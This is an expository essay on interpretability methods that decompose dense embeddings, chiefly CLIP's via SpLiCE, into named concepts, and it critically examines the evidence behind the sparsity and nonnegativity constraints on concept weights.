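# Sparsity and nonnegativity as interpretability constraints when dense embeddings are decomposed into concepts

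## Dense embeddings and their decomposition into named concepts

An embedding is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model uses to represent a word, an image or a piece of text. Inputs with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a computer can search and compare them by arithmetic. Most embeddings are dense (almost all their entries are nonzero), and no single entry has an evident meaning. Concept decomposition makes an embedding readable by rewriting it as a weighted sum of vectors that each stand for a concept a person can name. For example, the decomposition of a zebra photograph's embedding might give the largest weight to "zebra", a smaller one to "africa" and a still smaller one to "grazing".

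Researchers often put two conditions on this sum. Sparsity means that only a few concepts may have nonzero weights, and nonnegativity means that no weight may be negative. Both conditions are meant to make the result easier to understand, but they also limit how closely the sum can match the embedding it is supposed to explain.

### Why single coordinates are hard to read

An example from word embeddings shows the difficulty. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, counted how often English words appeared in each document and grammatical relation across a large collection of web pages. They then compressed the counts with singular value decomposition, which keeps as much of the variation in the data as possible in a few hundred coordinates. The resulting embeddings measure word similarity well. For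 example, the nearest neighbours of "pear" are "mango", "plum", "cranberry", "blueberry" and "melon".

The individual coordinates are harder to interpret. On the coordinate where "pear" has its largest weight, the words with the strongest positive association are "action", "records", "government", "record" and "search", and those with the strongest negative association are "sound", "need", "s", "species" and "award". None of these words suggests fruit. The rest of the embedding consists of small positive and negative values on several hundred coordinates, and the same coordinates are active for words of every type, including abstract nouns and function words.

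An embedding can capture similarity this well and still explain so little because similarity depends on the whole vector. It is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b, which equals a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). This is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Rotating all the embeddings together changes every coordinate but leaves every cosine the same, so if a model uses only the angles, nothing pushes its axes to line up with anything a person would recognise. The units of neural networks have the same problem. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, treat it as settled that single neurons mix several meanings and depend on the choice of axes, and that researchers should instead look for concepts in directions that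 run across many units.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Much of the recent work on named concepts concerns CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. Each training step embeds a batch of N pairs, compares every image with every text, and adjusts the encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. N was 32,768, so each image was compared with 32,767 texts from other pairs.

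This makes zero-shot classification possible, which means classifying images without training on the task. One puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog.", embeds the sentences, and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. The best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2 percent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Zero-shot accuracy can also be used to test a decomposition. One replaces the original embedding with the rebuilt vector and counts how many images are still classified correctly.

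The shared space also helps with interpreting embeddings, because embedding any English word gives a labeled direction in the space where the images lie.

### An embedding as a sum of concepts

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, build their method on these labelled directions. Let z be the embedding of an image. Each vector that stands for a concept is an atom, and the atoms together, set side by side as the columns of a matrix C, form the dictionary. When the atoms are embedded words or phrases, the dictionary is also called a vocabulary. A decomposition assigns each atom a weight, and the list of weights, w, is the code of the image. One then writes

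z ≈ Cw = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ.

The vector Cw on the right is the reconstruction. In the main SpLiCE experiments, z has 512 entries and there are 15,000 atoms. The length of z depends on the model. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) lists 512 dimensions for ViT-B/32, the version SpLiCE uses, and 768 for the larger ViT-L/14.

Bhalla and colleagues decompose the embedding of a zebra picture into "zebra" with weight 0.09, "africa" 0.05, "camels" 0.04, "ostrich" 0.03, "grazing" 0.02 and "short" 0.02. A photograph of a cat looking at a bathtub gives "cat" and "shower" at 0.05 each, "tabby cat", "scratching" and "shampoo" at 0.03, and "sink" at 0.02. A third picture shows a knife stuck in an orange with a sad face, and its decomposition includes "vitamin c", "oranges" and "fresh orange", but also "depression" and "unhappy". Each weight is the amount of a concept's vector, not a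 probability, so the weights need not add up to one. Not every concept names something in the picture, and "camels" and "shampoo" seem to be associated with what is shown.

A code of this kind differs from a list of similarity scores, in which each word is compared with the image separately. A picture of a tabby cat would score well on "cat", "tabby cat", "kitten" and "pet" alike. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) report in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that synonyms in a vocabulary push such scores towards uniformly positive values, so that far too many concepts seem present. Because the code is a sum of atoms, "cat" need not supply what "tabby cat" already accounts for.

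Writing a CLIP embedding as a sum of concepts assumes that CLIP combines content roughly by addition. Bhalla and colleagues tested this in what they call a toy setting. They placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank picture and a second in the bottom right quarter, embedded the composite, and solved for the two weights with which the separate embeddings approximate it. On three image collections the average weights fell between 0.42 and 0.48, close to the 0.5 each of a plain average. The cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the composite's actual embedding was about 0.75 for images and 0.88 for joined captions. These results are reasonable support for addition, but only as an approximation, since at a cosine of 0.75 about 44 percent of the embedding's squared length lies outside the sum. Two pictures pasted into opposite corners are also an easier case than a photograph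 in which things overlap and interact.

### How SpLiCE builds its vocabulary

SpLiCE takes its vocabulary from image captions. Bhalla and colleagues start with the most frequent single words and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400m, a public collection of image-text pairs on which they say most versions of CLIP are trained, though their discussion of limitations names the larger LAION-5B instead. They filter out sexual and other unsafe samples, then remove near-duplicates so that no two entries have a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also drop any two-word phrase whose embedding has a similarity above 0.9 to the average of its two words' embeddings, since such a phrase adds little to its parts. From what remains, they keep the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common phrases, including "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party".

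The 0.9 cutoff is mild. It corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so many closely related words remain, such as "oranges" and "fresh orange" in the example above.

Image and word embeddings need aligning before decomposition. CLIP places an image closer to its own caption than to other captions, but images and texts still occupy separate regions, a separation called the modality gap. In MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of around 0.3 within each group and around zero between them. They therefore subtract the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average atom from each atom, then rescale the results to length one. Here z and C refer to these centred vectors. Adding the image average back and rescaling again returns a vector to CLIP's own space. To see what the subtraction removes, they decomposed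 the image average and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which mostly describe photographs in general.

The source of the captions seems to matter less than the number of words in the vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues built a second 10,000-word vocabulary from MSCOCO captions, and it performed almost exactly like the LAION vocabulary of the same size, both in cosine similarity and in zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Vocabularies of 5,000 words matched the larger ones in cosine similarity but classified images less accurately. The method needs only a text encoder that shares a space with the embeddings, so it can also be applied to other inputs. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies it to embeddings of geographic locations.

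### Why a close reconstruction is not enough

With a dictionary of this size and no restriction on the weights, a close match between Cw and z is not evidence of a good decomposition. The equation Cw = z is a system of 512 equations, one for each entry of z, in 15,000 unknowns. *On the error of estimating the sparsest solution of underdetermined linear systems* (2011) states that such systems usually have infinitely many solutions, although a sparse one may be unique.

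Since C has more columns than rows, Cv = 0 for some lists of weights v that are not all zero, which means their weighted atoms cancel out. The solutions of Cv = 0 form a space of at least 15,000 − 512 = 14,488 dimensions. If w reproduces z exactly, then so does w + v, because C(w + v) = Cw + Cv = z + 0 = z.

An invented case with two dimensions and three atoms makes the consequence visible. Let "dog" be (1, 0), "grass" (0, 1) and "park" (0.6, 0.8), and let the image embedding be z = (0.6, 0.8). For every number t, the weights

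dog = 0.6 − 0.6t, grass = 0.8 − 0.8t, park = t

give z without error. At t = 0 the image contains a dog and grass. At t = 1 it contains a park and nothing else. At t = 2 it is a double helping of park from which one has taken away 0.6 of a dog and 0.8 of grass. The three descriptions disagree about what is in the picture, and the reconstruction is perfect each time.

With 15,000 atoms the freedom is far greater. We can give any atom, say "submarine", any weight, say 5, and as long as the other 14,999 atoms still span the space, some set of weights on them will make up the difference exactly, whatever the photograph shows. Even 15,000 random directions instead of words would reproduce every embedding just as well, and SpLiCE's experiments include such a random dictionary as a baseline. If text atoms span the space, unrestricted weights can always fully reconstruct an image embedding from them.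 The different geometries of images and texts, which Peirone and colleagues say prevent a full reconstruction, are then an obstacle only when the weights are constrained.

A criterion other than accuracy must therefore determine which concepts count as present. Bhalla and colleagues impose three requirements, which they justify by what people can understand rather than by the need for a unique answer. The atoms must be readable, so each consists of one or two English words. The decomposition must be concise, so only a few atoms have nonzero weights. It must also build the embedding up from concepts that it contains, so no weight may be negative. They compute w by solving an optimization problem that encodes the last two requirements.

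### Fixed vocabularies and learned dictionaries

SpLiCE fixes the dictionary C in advance and computes only the weights. The older and still more common approach learns both from the data. Murphy and colleagues did this for words, with a penalty that favours sparse weights and a ban on negative ones, and "pear" then looks quite different. Its largest weight, 0.84, is on a fruit atom whose top words are "raspberry", "peach", "pear", "mango" and "melon". The next weights are 0.25, on another fruit atom headed by "peaches", "apricots" and "pears", and 0.10, on a tree atom headed by "birch", "fir" and "spruce".

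These atoms have no names, however, so a person reads each atom's top words and supplies one. This is easy for the trees but harder for the next atom in the list, where "kreme", "pillsbury", "falafel" and "brownie" might stand for snacks or for supermarket products. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary and compute an embedding's sparse code in a single pass, also need this step. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) describes interpreting each learned vector by what the inputs that activate it have in common, whereas SpLiCE starts from natural-language terms. Peirone and colleagues object that the first approach moves interpretation into the labelling, which can produce labels that are too broad or too simple. Some methods combine the two approaches. DN-CBM, which they discuss, first trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP image embeddings and then gives each learned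 atom the closest word from a vocabulary.

Learning the dictionary adds a second ambiguity to the one described above. For any invertible matrix M, Cw equals (CM)(M⁻¹w), so without constraints one can replace the dictionary C with CM and adjust the codes to fit. Constraints narrow the choice but in practice do not determine a single dictionary. Rocchi and colleagues cite findings that small changes in a sparse autoencoder's sparsity, dictionary size or starting values lead to very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error, so the error cannot be used to identify the meaningful one.

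A fixed vocabulary avoids this second ambiguity but is limited to what its words can express. Bhalla and colleagues found that many ImageNet classes are animal species, such as the American Staffordshire terrier, that are hard to describe in one or two words, and that adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly. A word may also have more than one meaning. Radford and colleagues noticed that CLIP's text encoder, given only a class name, cannot distinguish a construction crane from the bird, or a boxer dog from an athlete. An atom made from the word "crane" alone is ambiguous in the same way, so even a readable label may not make clear what the atom stands for.

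## Why an explanation should use few concepts

A decomposition with too many concepts is hard to understand, even when each concept has a clear label. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model that classifies photographs by scene. The explanation of one "bedroom" prediction is a weighted sum of 37 concepts, from "bed" at 4.2, "coffee table" at −1.5 and "sky" at 1.3 down to "spotlight" and "flower" at −0.1 each.

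Sparsity is meant to prevent this. Hardly anyone disputes that shorter lists are easier to read, but a method also needs some idea of how many concepts to allow. The evidence for particular numbers is much weaker than the general case for short lists.

### The argument in SpLiCE

Bhalla and colleagues want decompositions to be simple and concise. They cite work in computational linguistics, neuroscience and interpretability to argue that a model of meaning should be sparse to match human understanding. According to the sources they cite, people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts and describe concepts and objects with up to 20 properties.

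The general claim draws on work about rather different subjects. In linguistics, Murphy and colleagues, among others, studied word embeddings. The neuroscience work consists of two papers from the 1990s by Olshausen and Field on sparse codes for natural images, which they propose as a model of the visual cortex. Even if the visual cortex does use a sparse code, that is little evidence about how long a written explanation should be, because people don't read their own neural activity.

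Bhalla and colleagues also have a separate argument, which is about images and does not depend on readers. Suppose that k concepts exist, and that a list ω of k numbers records how prevalent each one is in a given image. They assume that at most α of these numbers are nonzero, where α is much smaller than k. They make three further assumptions about CLIP:

- its embeddings depend only on ω, and ignore such things as lighting and camera angle
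- they are linear in ω
- an image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding

A sparse decomposition then follows in a few steps. Let eᵢ be the list with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, so that ω = ω₁e₁ + … + ωₖeₖ. By linearity, the image's embedding z is the sum of the embeddings that belong to the single concepts e₁ to eₖ, weighted by ω₁ to ωₖ. Images and texts share embeddings, so the text embedding cᵢ can replace the image embedding of concept i. This gives

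z = ω₁c₁ + ω₂c₂ + … + ωₖcₖ.

At most α of the weights are nonzero, and the code w equals ω. If a picture contains five concepts, five atoms reconstruct its embedding exactly.

Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that these assumptions hold exactly. They defend the sparsity assumption by saying that real images and texts rarely have complex content. How plausible this is depends on what counts as a concept. "Dog", "puppy", "pet", "animal" and "fur" may all apply to a single picture, so the number of concepts in the same picture grows with the vocabulary.

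The argument from images and the argument from readers can also conflict. If a photograph of a busy market contained 60 concepts that CLIP encodes, and a reader could cope with only 15, a decomposition short enough to read would leave out most of what the embedding contains. Sparsity would then make the explanation more readable but less faithful, whereas it would not reduce faithfulness if images really were sparse.

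### The study behind the limit of 32

The figure of 32 comes from an experiment Ramaswamy and colleagues ran with 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants rated their machine learning experience at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, between having heard of a few ideas and knowing the basics.

The researchers explained the scene classifier with one weighted list of concepts per scene. They obtained the weights by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from labels of what each image contains. They penalized the absolute values of the weights to keep the lists short, and varied the penalty to produce explanations with a total of 8, 16 or 32 concepts.

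The instructions to participants included an example. The score for "golf course" starts at 3.71. It rises by 2.61 if the photograph contains grass, 1.85 for sky and 1.03 for a person, and falls by 1.94 for a building, 1.75 for a wall and 0.87 for a road. A photograph that contains only grass and sky therefore scores 3.71 + 2.61 + 1.85 = 8.17. According to the explanation, the classifier will predict the scene with the highest score.

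In the main task, participants looked at a photograph and ticked every concept on the list they thought was present. As they ticked, a computer added up the scores of four candidate scenes. They then chose the scene they expected the classifier to predict. Each participant saw lists of only one length. A separate group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking every concept correctly leads to the right answer.

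Most groups had 25 members, who each judged ten photographs. The group with 32 concepts had 50 members, who judged five each, because the researchers found that judging all ten with that many concepts took too long and was overwhelming.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Concepts recognised, of those present | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
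| Accuracy in predicting the classifier's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The participants then saw a chart of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts agree with the classifier. Longer explanations agreed more often. When asked which length they preferred, 28 percent chose 8 concepts, 33 percent chose 16 and 21 percent chose 32. Only 6 percent chose 64, which leaves about 12 percent for 4. One participant wrote "the lesser, the better", while another preferred 32 because they considered it the most correct.

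Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude from these results that explanations become much less useful in practice when they use more than 32 concepts. They note that some existing methods use all 1,197 concepts labelled in a standard image collection.

### How firm the limit is

The experiment supports keeping explanations short, but it does not establish 32 concepts as an upper limit. No participant worked with more than 32, and accuracy hardly changed across the range tested.

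The number 32 comes from people's preferences and partly reflects the options they were given. Each option was double the previous one, so someone who wanted 40 concepts had to choose 32 or 64. The median choice was 16, so if the preferences are used to guide design, they support 16 at least as much as 32.

Recognition fell by 10.7 percentage points as the lists grew from 8 to 16 concepts, and by another 4.2 from 16 to 32. The standard deviations were large, about 25 to 29 points. If they describe differences between participants, the fall from 8 to 32 concepts is a little over twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of a real decline. The fall from 16 to 32 is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

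The drop in recognition also may not reflect a limit on how many concepts a person can understand. Participants with 8 concepts took about 2.2 seconds per concept, and those with 32 took about 1.4, so people may have hurried through the longer checklists. Longer lists also contain different concepts. The 32-concept list in the study's materials includes "ashcan", "pedestal", "awning" and "trade name", which are harder to spot than sky or grass.

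The accuracy figures are even weaker evidence about understanding. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated accuracy from the participants' ticks, taking the scene with the highest resulting score. Participants judged only what was in the picture, and a computer weighed the concepts. Accuracy may have stayed level with longer lists because they spread the score over more concepts, so each missed one matters less. The group with example images had no ticks to add up, so its 60 percent must come from the participants' own choices. The comparison between concepts and examples is therefore uneven, and the gap of less than five points is within the range of chance anyway.

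The participants had to check every concept on the list, including those absent from the picture, whereas readers of a SpLiCE decomposition see only concepts with nonzero weights and don't have to check them. The scene explanations also had signed weights, unlike SpLiCE's, so the presence of a wall counted against "golf course". Both differences suggest that people could manage more concepts in SpLiCE than in the experiment. But a reader of SpLiCE has to combine the concepts into an overall impression without a computer to add them up, so it is hard to say whether the limit for SpLiCE would be higher or lower than 32, or whether there is a sharp limit at all.

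The experiment measured recognition and preference, so later papers overstate the result when they treat the figure as a fact about human ability. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) cites the experiment for the claim that people can realistically reason with only a small number of concepts, typically 16 or 32. Bhalla and colleagues (2024) write that users understand explanations best with fewer than 32.

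*UFO*, a method for adjusting how understandable and how faithful a concept explanation is, limits the number of concepts an explanation uses. The main experiments set this limit at 16. The method starts with all available concepts, and a penalty that grows during training pushes the weights of all but 16 to zero.

According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, how easy an explanation is to understand depends on the number of concepts, the complexity of the functions that link features, concepts and predictions, and how the explanation expresses each concept. They consider it easiest to reason about whether a bed is present, harder to reason about a probability of 0.74 that it is, and hardest to reason about a number on an open scale. Restricting concepts to present or absent can also make an explanation less faithful to the model. For a model that separates indoor from outdoor scenes, explanations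 with 16 concepts had an average distance of 0.93 from the model's outputs when concepts could take any value, and 4.20 when they could only be present or absent.

By this ranking, a SpLiCE code with 16 concepts is harder to read than a plain list of 16 words, because each concept comes with a weight, such as 0.02 for "grazing", that has no fixed maximum. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that future work could restrict these weights to zero or one.

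### What feature norms measure

The figure of 20 properties comes from feature norms, which researchers compile by giving participants a word such as "dog", asking them to list its properties and pooling the answers. Bhalla and colleagues cite three such collections, by Garrard and colleagues (2001), McRae and colleagues (2005), and Vinson and Vigliocco (2008). Murphy and colleagues cite the same three and say that the pooled description of a concrete concept usually has about 10 to 20 properties.

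A pooled description combines several people's answers rather than reporting any one person's. Its length depends on how many people the researchers asked and how many of them had to mention a property before it counted. Bhalla and colleagues do not mention this when they write that participants describe concepts with up to 20 properties.

A bigger problem is that the norms record the properties people volunteer, which can be far fewer than they can take in. Someone asked to describe dogs might write only that they bark, have fur and have four legs, but would agree at once that dogs breathe, sleep and have kidneys. Listing properties takes effort, and people tend to leave out those that are obvious or don't set the thing apart. Someone reading a finished list only has to recognise each item, so the norms don't set an upper limit on how long the list can be.

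The norms also describe general categories, whereas a photograph usually shows several things in a setting. Even if 20 properties were the right number for "car", a street scene would contain cars, shops and people, each with their own properties.

Murphy and colleagues use the norms for a different purpose, to which the norms are better suited. They argue about how people might store word meanings economically. The features that describe one kind of thing are mostly useless for another. For example, limbs belong to animals and wheels to vehicles, and some features are narrower still, such as antennae for insects or stripes for certain animals. Covering a whole adult vocabulary therefore requires a wide range of features, though any single word uses only a few. This supports codes with few nonzero weights over a large dictionary, but it does not imply a particular number of nonzero weights.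 Murphy and colleagues also argue that people store only positive facts, which bears on nonnegativity.

Their own word embeddings use many more features per word than the norms do, with about 50 active on average. The method needed at least 1,000 features to perform well, while the dense embeddings they compared it with did best with 200 to 300. Sparsity thus made each word's description shorter but required a larger dictionary.

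### Memory and the length of explanations

Research on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time, suggests much lower numbers. The psychologist George Miller estimated its span at about seven items in 1956, and Nelson Cowan argued for about four in 2001. Both estimates concern what people can retain without help. Someone reading a decomposition can look back at it, so a list of 15 concepts can still be readable even if nobody could repeat it from memory.

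These limits matter more when the reader has to consider several concepts together, for example to judge whether they explain a surprising classification. But the number of words is a poor measure of the load on working memory, because Miller's and Cowan's estimates count chunks, which are units that a person already treats as a whole. "Zebra", "africa" and "grazing" combine easily into one familiar scene, so they are easier to hold in mind than three unrelated words. If this carries over to decompositions, a long list of closely related concepts could be easier to follow than a short list of unconnected ones, and counting nonzero weights would not capture the difference.

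Experiments that vary the length of an explanation and observe how people use it would be more direct evidence. When Ramaswamy and colleagues designed such an experiment, they knew of no earlier one on concept explanations for vision models. They mention a 2019 study by Lage and colleagues on the complexity of decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. A limit on the length of rules would not transfer directly to decompositions, because a reader has to check a rule's conditions and a single unmet condition can make the rule fail, while overlooking a concept with a small weight changes a weighted sum little.

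### Short explanations that cover many images

Short explanations can also be justified without relying on a measured human limit. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sets of concepts that account for a classifier's decision. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased from the embedding, and that no longer does so if any concept is removed from the set. For some pictures that the model correctly classifies as ships, "harbour" alone is enough. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction.

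A single image can have many such explanations. With one combination of algorithms, Canizales and colleagues found an average of about 548 abductive explanations for each correctly classified car. They write that the total number, which can reach the thousands, exceeds the cognitive capacity of a human analyst, though they give no figure for that capacity. When they test whether the most frequent explanations recur in new images, they compare only the top five, because they consider far larger numbers impractical for people. Human limits are thus a reason to select among explanations, but the exact cutoff is a matter of judgement.

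Their main evidence for short explanations concerns coverage, the share of images to which an explanation applies. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than those with three or more. In most of the cases they studied, ten or fewer explanations together covered every image. They infer that looking for long explanations is unnecessary.

Part of this result follows from how explanations are compared. Two explanations count as the same only if they contain exactly the same concepts with the same signs, so a set of four concepts can differ between two images in more ways than a single concept can. The search also favoured short sets, because the algorithm that tries every combination stopped at two concepts to save time. The longer sets came from methods that examine only some of the combinations. It still seems likely that a few concepts are often enough to settle a classification,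 but the advantage of short explanations may be smaller than it looks.

SpLiCE also aims to describe the whole embedding, which usually takes more concepts than explaining a single decision. "Harbour" may be enough to explain the prediction "ship", but it leaves out the people on the quay, the weather and whatever else the embedding contains.

### Vocabulary, active atoms and displayed atoms

Numbers such as 32 are easy to misapply because a decomposition involves three counts. The vocabulary contains all the atoms the method can use. The active atoms are those with a nonzero weight for a particular input, and sparsity limits their number. The displayed atoms are those a reader sees.

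SpLiCE has a vocabulary of 15,000 atoms, but Bhalla and colleagues recommend only about 10 to 30 active atoms per image, and they use 5 to 20 in their main experiments. They control this number indirectly, through the strength of the penalty on the weights, so it varies from image to image. Their example pictures have between 7 and 20 active atoms, of which they display the top seven. Participants in their user study saw the top six.

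A large vocabulary does not in itself burden the reader, who never sees most of it, and it can even make codes shorter. For example, the single atom "tabby cat" can replace "cat" and "striped". But if every possible caption were an atom, each image would need only one nonzero weight, and the complexity would move from the code into the label, which would be a full sentence. The number of active atoms is therefore a meaningful measure of simplicity only when the atoms themselves are simple. SpLiCE keeps them simple by limiting each to one or two words.

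The size of the vocabulary can also affect computing time. Canizales and colleagues use 150 to 300 concepts because they have to search through combinations. A vocabulary of 300 has 44,850 possible pairs, while one of 15,000 has more than 112 million. But a vocabulary can also be too small. If erasing every concept in it doesn't change the prediction, it lacks the concepts the prediction depends on.

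The limit of 32 is best compared with the number of displayed atoms, because participants in the Mechanical Turk experiment saw every concept on their list. SpLiCE's figures display far fewer, at six or seven. Bhalla and colleagues, however, use the limit to justify a small number of active atoms, and they do not apply it strictly. In one set of tests, they use decompositions with 20 to 35 active atoms, call this range human-interpretable, and report only a minor loss of accuracy.

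Sparsity makes it more likely that the few concepts shown to a reader fairly summarize the whole code. One could compute a dense code with thousands of nonzero weights and show only the seven largest, but the hidden weights would still be part of the sum. If all weights were equal, seven atoms would make up 35 percent of the total weight in a code with 20 active atoms, but only 0.7 percent in a code with 1,000.

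Even a sparse code can have substantial weight on atoms that the display leaves out. The six weights shown in SpLiCE's zebra example add up to 0.25, and the smallest is 0.02. If such a code had 20 active atoms, the 14 not shown could each weigh up to about 0.02 and together reach 0.28, more than the six shown. Readers can judge how much the omitted atoms matter only if the display also gives the number of active atoms and the share of the total weight that it leaves out.

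How many atoms to display also depends on what the reader wants to find out. Bhalla and colleagues used SpLiCE to look for biases in CIFAR100 by combining the decompositions of all the images in a class. For the class "woman", "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts. For "man", the only clothing concepts in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They checked the images by hand and found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. A list of seven concepts might have been enough to recognise what either class contains, but it could not have shown that swimwear was missing from the top 50 for men.

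## Why the weights should not be negative

A short list of concepts can still confuse a reader if some of its weights are negative. Suppose the decomposition of a zebra photograph gave "zebra" 0.09, "grazing" 0.02 and "snow" −0.04. The negative weight might mean that the photograph contains no snow, that it shows the opposite of snow (though it is unclear what that would be), or that another atom added too much snow and the method subtracted some. Nonnegativity avoids this ambiguity by forbidding negative weights.

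Bhalla and colleagues justify sparsity with an idealised model of images, and nonnegativity follows from the same model. In that model, each weight in the code equals the prevalence of one concept in the image, and prevalence cannot be negative.

Centring weakens this derivation. SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding, so a code of zeros represents the average image, not an empty one. If "person" has an average prevalence of 0.2 and an image shows nobody, the subtraction leaves −0.2 of "person". SpLiCE also centres the atoms, which can offset this deficit, but the offset is exact only in special cases, such as when the prevalences in every image add up to one and the average atom equals the average image embedding. A negative weight could therefore sensibly mean that the image contains less of a concept than average.

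The case for nonnegativity thus needs further support. Researchers have based their arguments on how people store knowledge, what a negated concept could mean, and how positive and negative terms cancel in a sum. If one of these arguments fails, the others can still hold.

### Storing only positive facts

Murphy and colleagues argue that it would be wasteful for people to store every negative property of a concept, such as the fact that dogs have no wheels or that airplanes are not used for communication. They conclude that a plausible model of word meaning should store only positive facts, so they allow no negative weights in their word codes.

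A dog lacks countless properties, so storing every absence would be impractical. But storing a few absences can save space when they correct a general rule. Suppose that 95 out of a hundred kinds of bird fly. Recording "flies" separately for each takes 95 entries. Recording once that birds fly, and adding five exceptions such as the penguin, takes six.

The word codes themselves say little about whether absences are useful, because Murphy and colleagues removed much of the relevant information before computing them. They scored how strongly a word w goes with a context f by pointwise mutual information,

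PMI(w, f) = log [ p(w, f) / (p(w) p(f)) ],

which is positive if the two occur together more often than chance predicts and negative if they do so less often. They then replaced every negative score with zero. If "dog" occurred with "wheels" half as often as chance predicts, its score would be log 0.5, or about −0.69, and the table would show the same zero as for a pair that never occurred at all. This is a common way to treat word counts and generally works well. It also means that the method started from data in which "unusually rare" and "not observed" already looked the same.

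### Absences in the feature norms

Murphy and colleagues appeal to the feature norms. The norms do contain negative properties, but these are scarce because of how researchers collect and edit the norms.

*The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) presents norms for 638 concepts, each shown to 30 people. For "turtle", 23 participants wrote that it has a shell, 18 that it swims, and one that it is not dangerous. The published norms include only properties that at least two people gave, and the older norms of McRae and colleagues required five out of 30, so both exclude a remark like the last one if only one person makes it.

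The form that participants filled in may also have discouraged negative answers. For each property, they chose a relation from a menu that offered "is", "has", "does", "made of" and an open option for anything else, but not "is not" or "lacks". Participants could still type a negative property, as the turtle example shows.

Other absences are worded positively, so a search for the word "not" would miss them. *From concepts to models* (2015) uses more than 7,000 pairs of concepts and properties from the McRae norms. Three native English speakers judged whether each property holds for all, most, some, few or no instances of its concept. The pairs include "inanimate" (lacking life) for an anchor and "blind" (lacking sight) for an ape.

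A nonnegative code can express an absence if its vocabulary has a word for it. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed one photograph into atoms that included "blackandwhite bw", which amounts to a lack of colour. The constraint forbids subtracting "colour" but permits adding this atom. English has words for some absences, such as "bald" and "empty", but it has no everyday word for a street without cars.

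The rarity of negative properties in the norms is weak evidence that people do not store them, since the norms also omit much that everyone knows. *Principled connections guide semantic feature production* reports that people who think about scissors tend not to recall the handles. The norms come closer to recording what people find worth mentioning, which may be a better guide for a description that someone has to read. This supports a mostly positive description with an occasional negative property, but not a ban on negative weights.

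*From concepts to models* argues that a full definition of a concept needs the whole range of relations, from "all cats are mammals" to "no cats fly". One could reply that the second fact doesn't need to be recorded, because people can infer it from a complete description of cats that doesn't mention flying.

That reply works only for lists that are nearly complete, and SpLiCE's are not. Because the weights are nonnegative, readers have to infer absences from missing concepts, and sparsity makes that inference unreliable. A concept may have zero weight because a related atom already covers it, or because it is faint and including it would increase the penalty by more than it would reduce the error. A missing "person" therefore does not mean that the picture shows nobody.

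### Why "tiger" has no opposite

Bhalla and colleagues also argue that negative concepts generally carry no meaning. They point out that a few concepts have natural opposites, so one might read a negative weight on "day" as "night", but "tiger" has no opposite.

Bhalla and colleagues support this with a remark by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, that "negations of concepts are not as understandable as positive concepts", though they quote it with "interpretable" in place of "understandable". Zhou, Sun and colleagues claim only that negated concepts are less understandable, not that they are meaningless.

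Zhou and colleagues assert in a single sentence that the weights should not be negative, and they do not test the claim. Their method explains how an image classifier recognises a class. The classifier's last layer has one vector for each class, and the method approximates that vector by a weighted sum of concept vectors from a dictionary of 660 objects and parts. At each step it adds the concept that most reduces the remaining error while keeping all weights positive. For one prediction of "topiary garden", it attributes 21 percent of the score to "hedge", 8 percent to "palm" and smaller shares to five other concepts, including "sculpture" and "sheep", but does not attribute the remaining 46 percent to any concept.

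Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged which of two explanations of the same prediction was more reasonable. On average, they preferred the concept explanations to heatmaps, which only mark the important regions of an image, and to an earlier method that labels individual units of the network. The concept explanations always had positive coefficients, so the study did not test whether negative ones would have been harder to follow.

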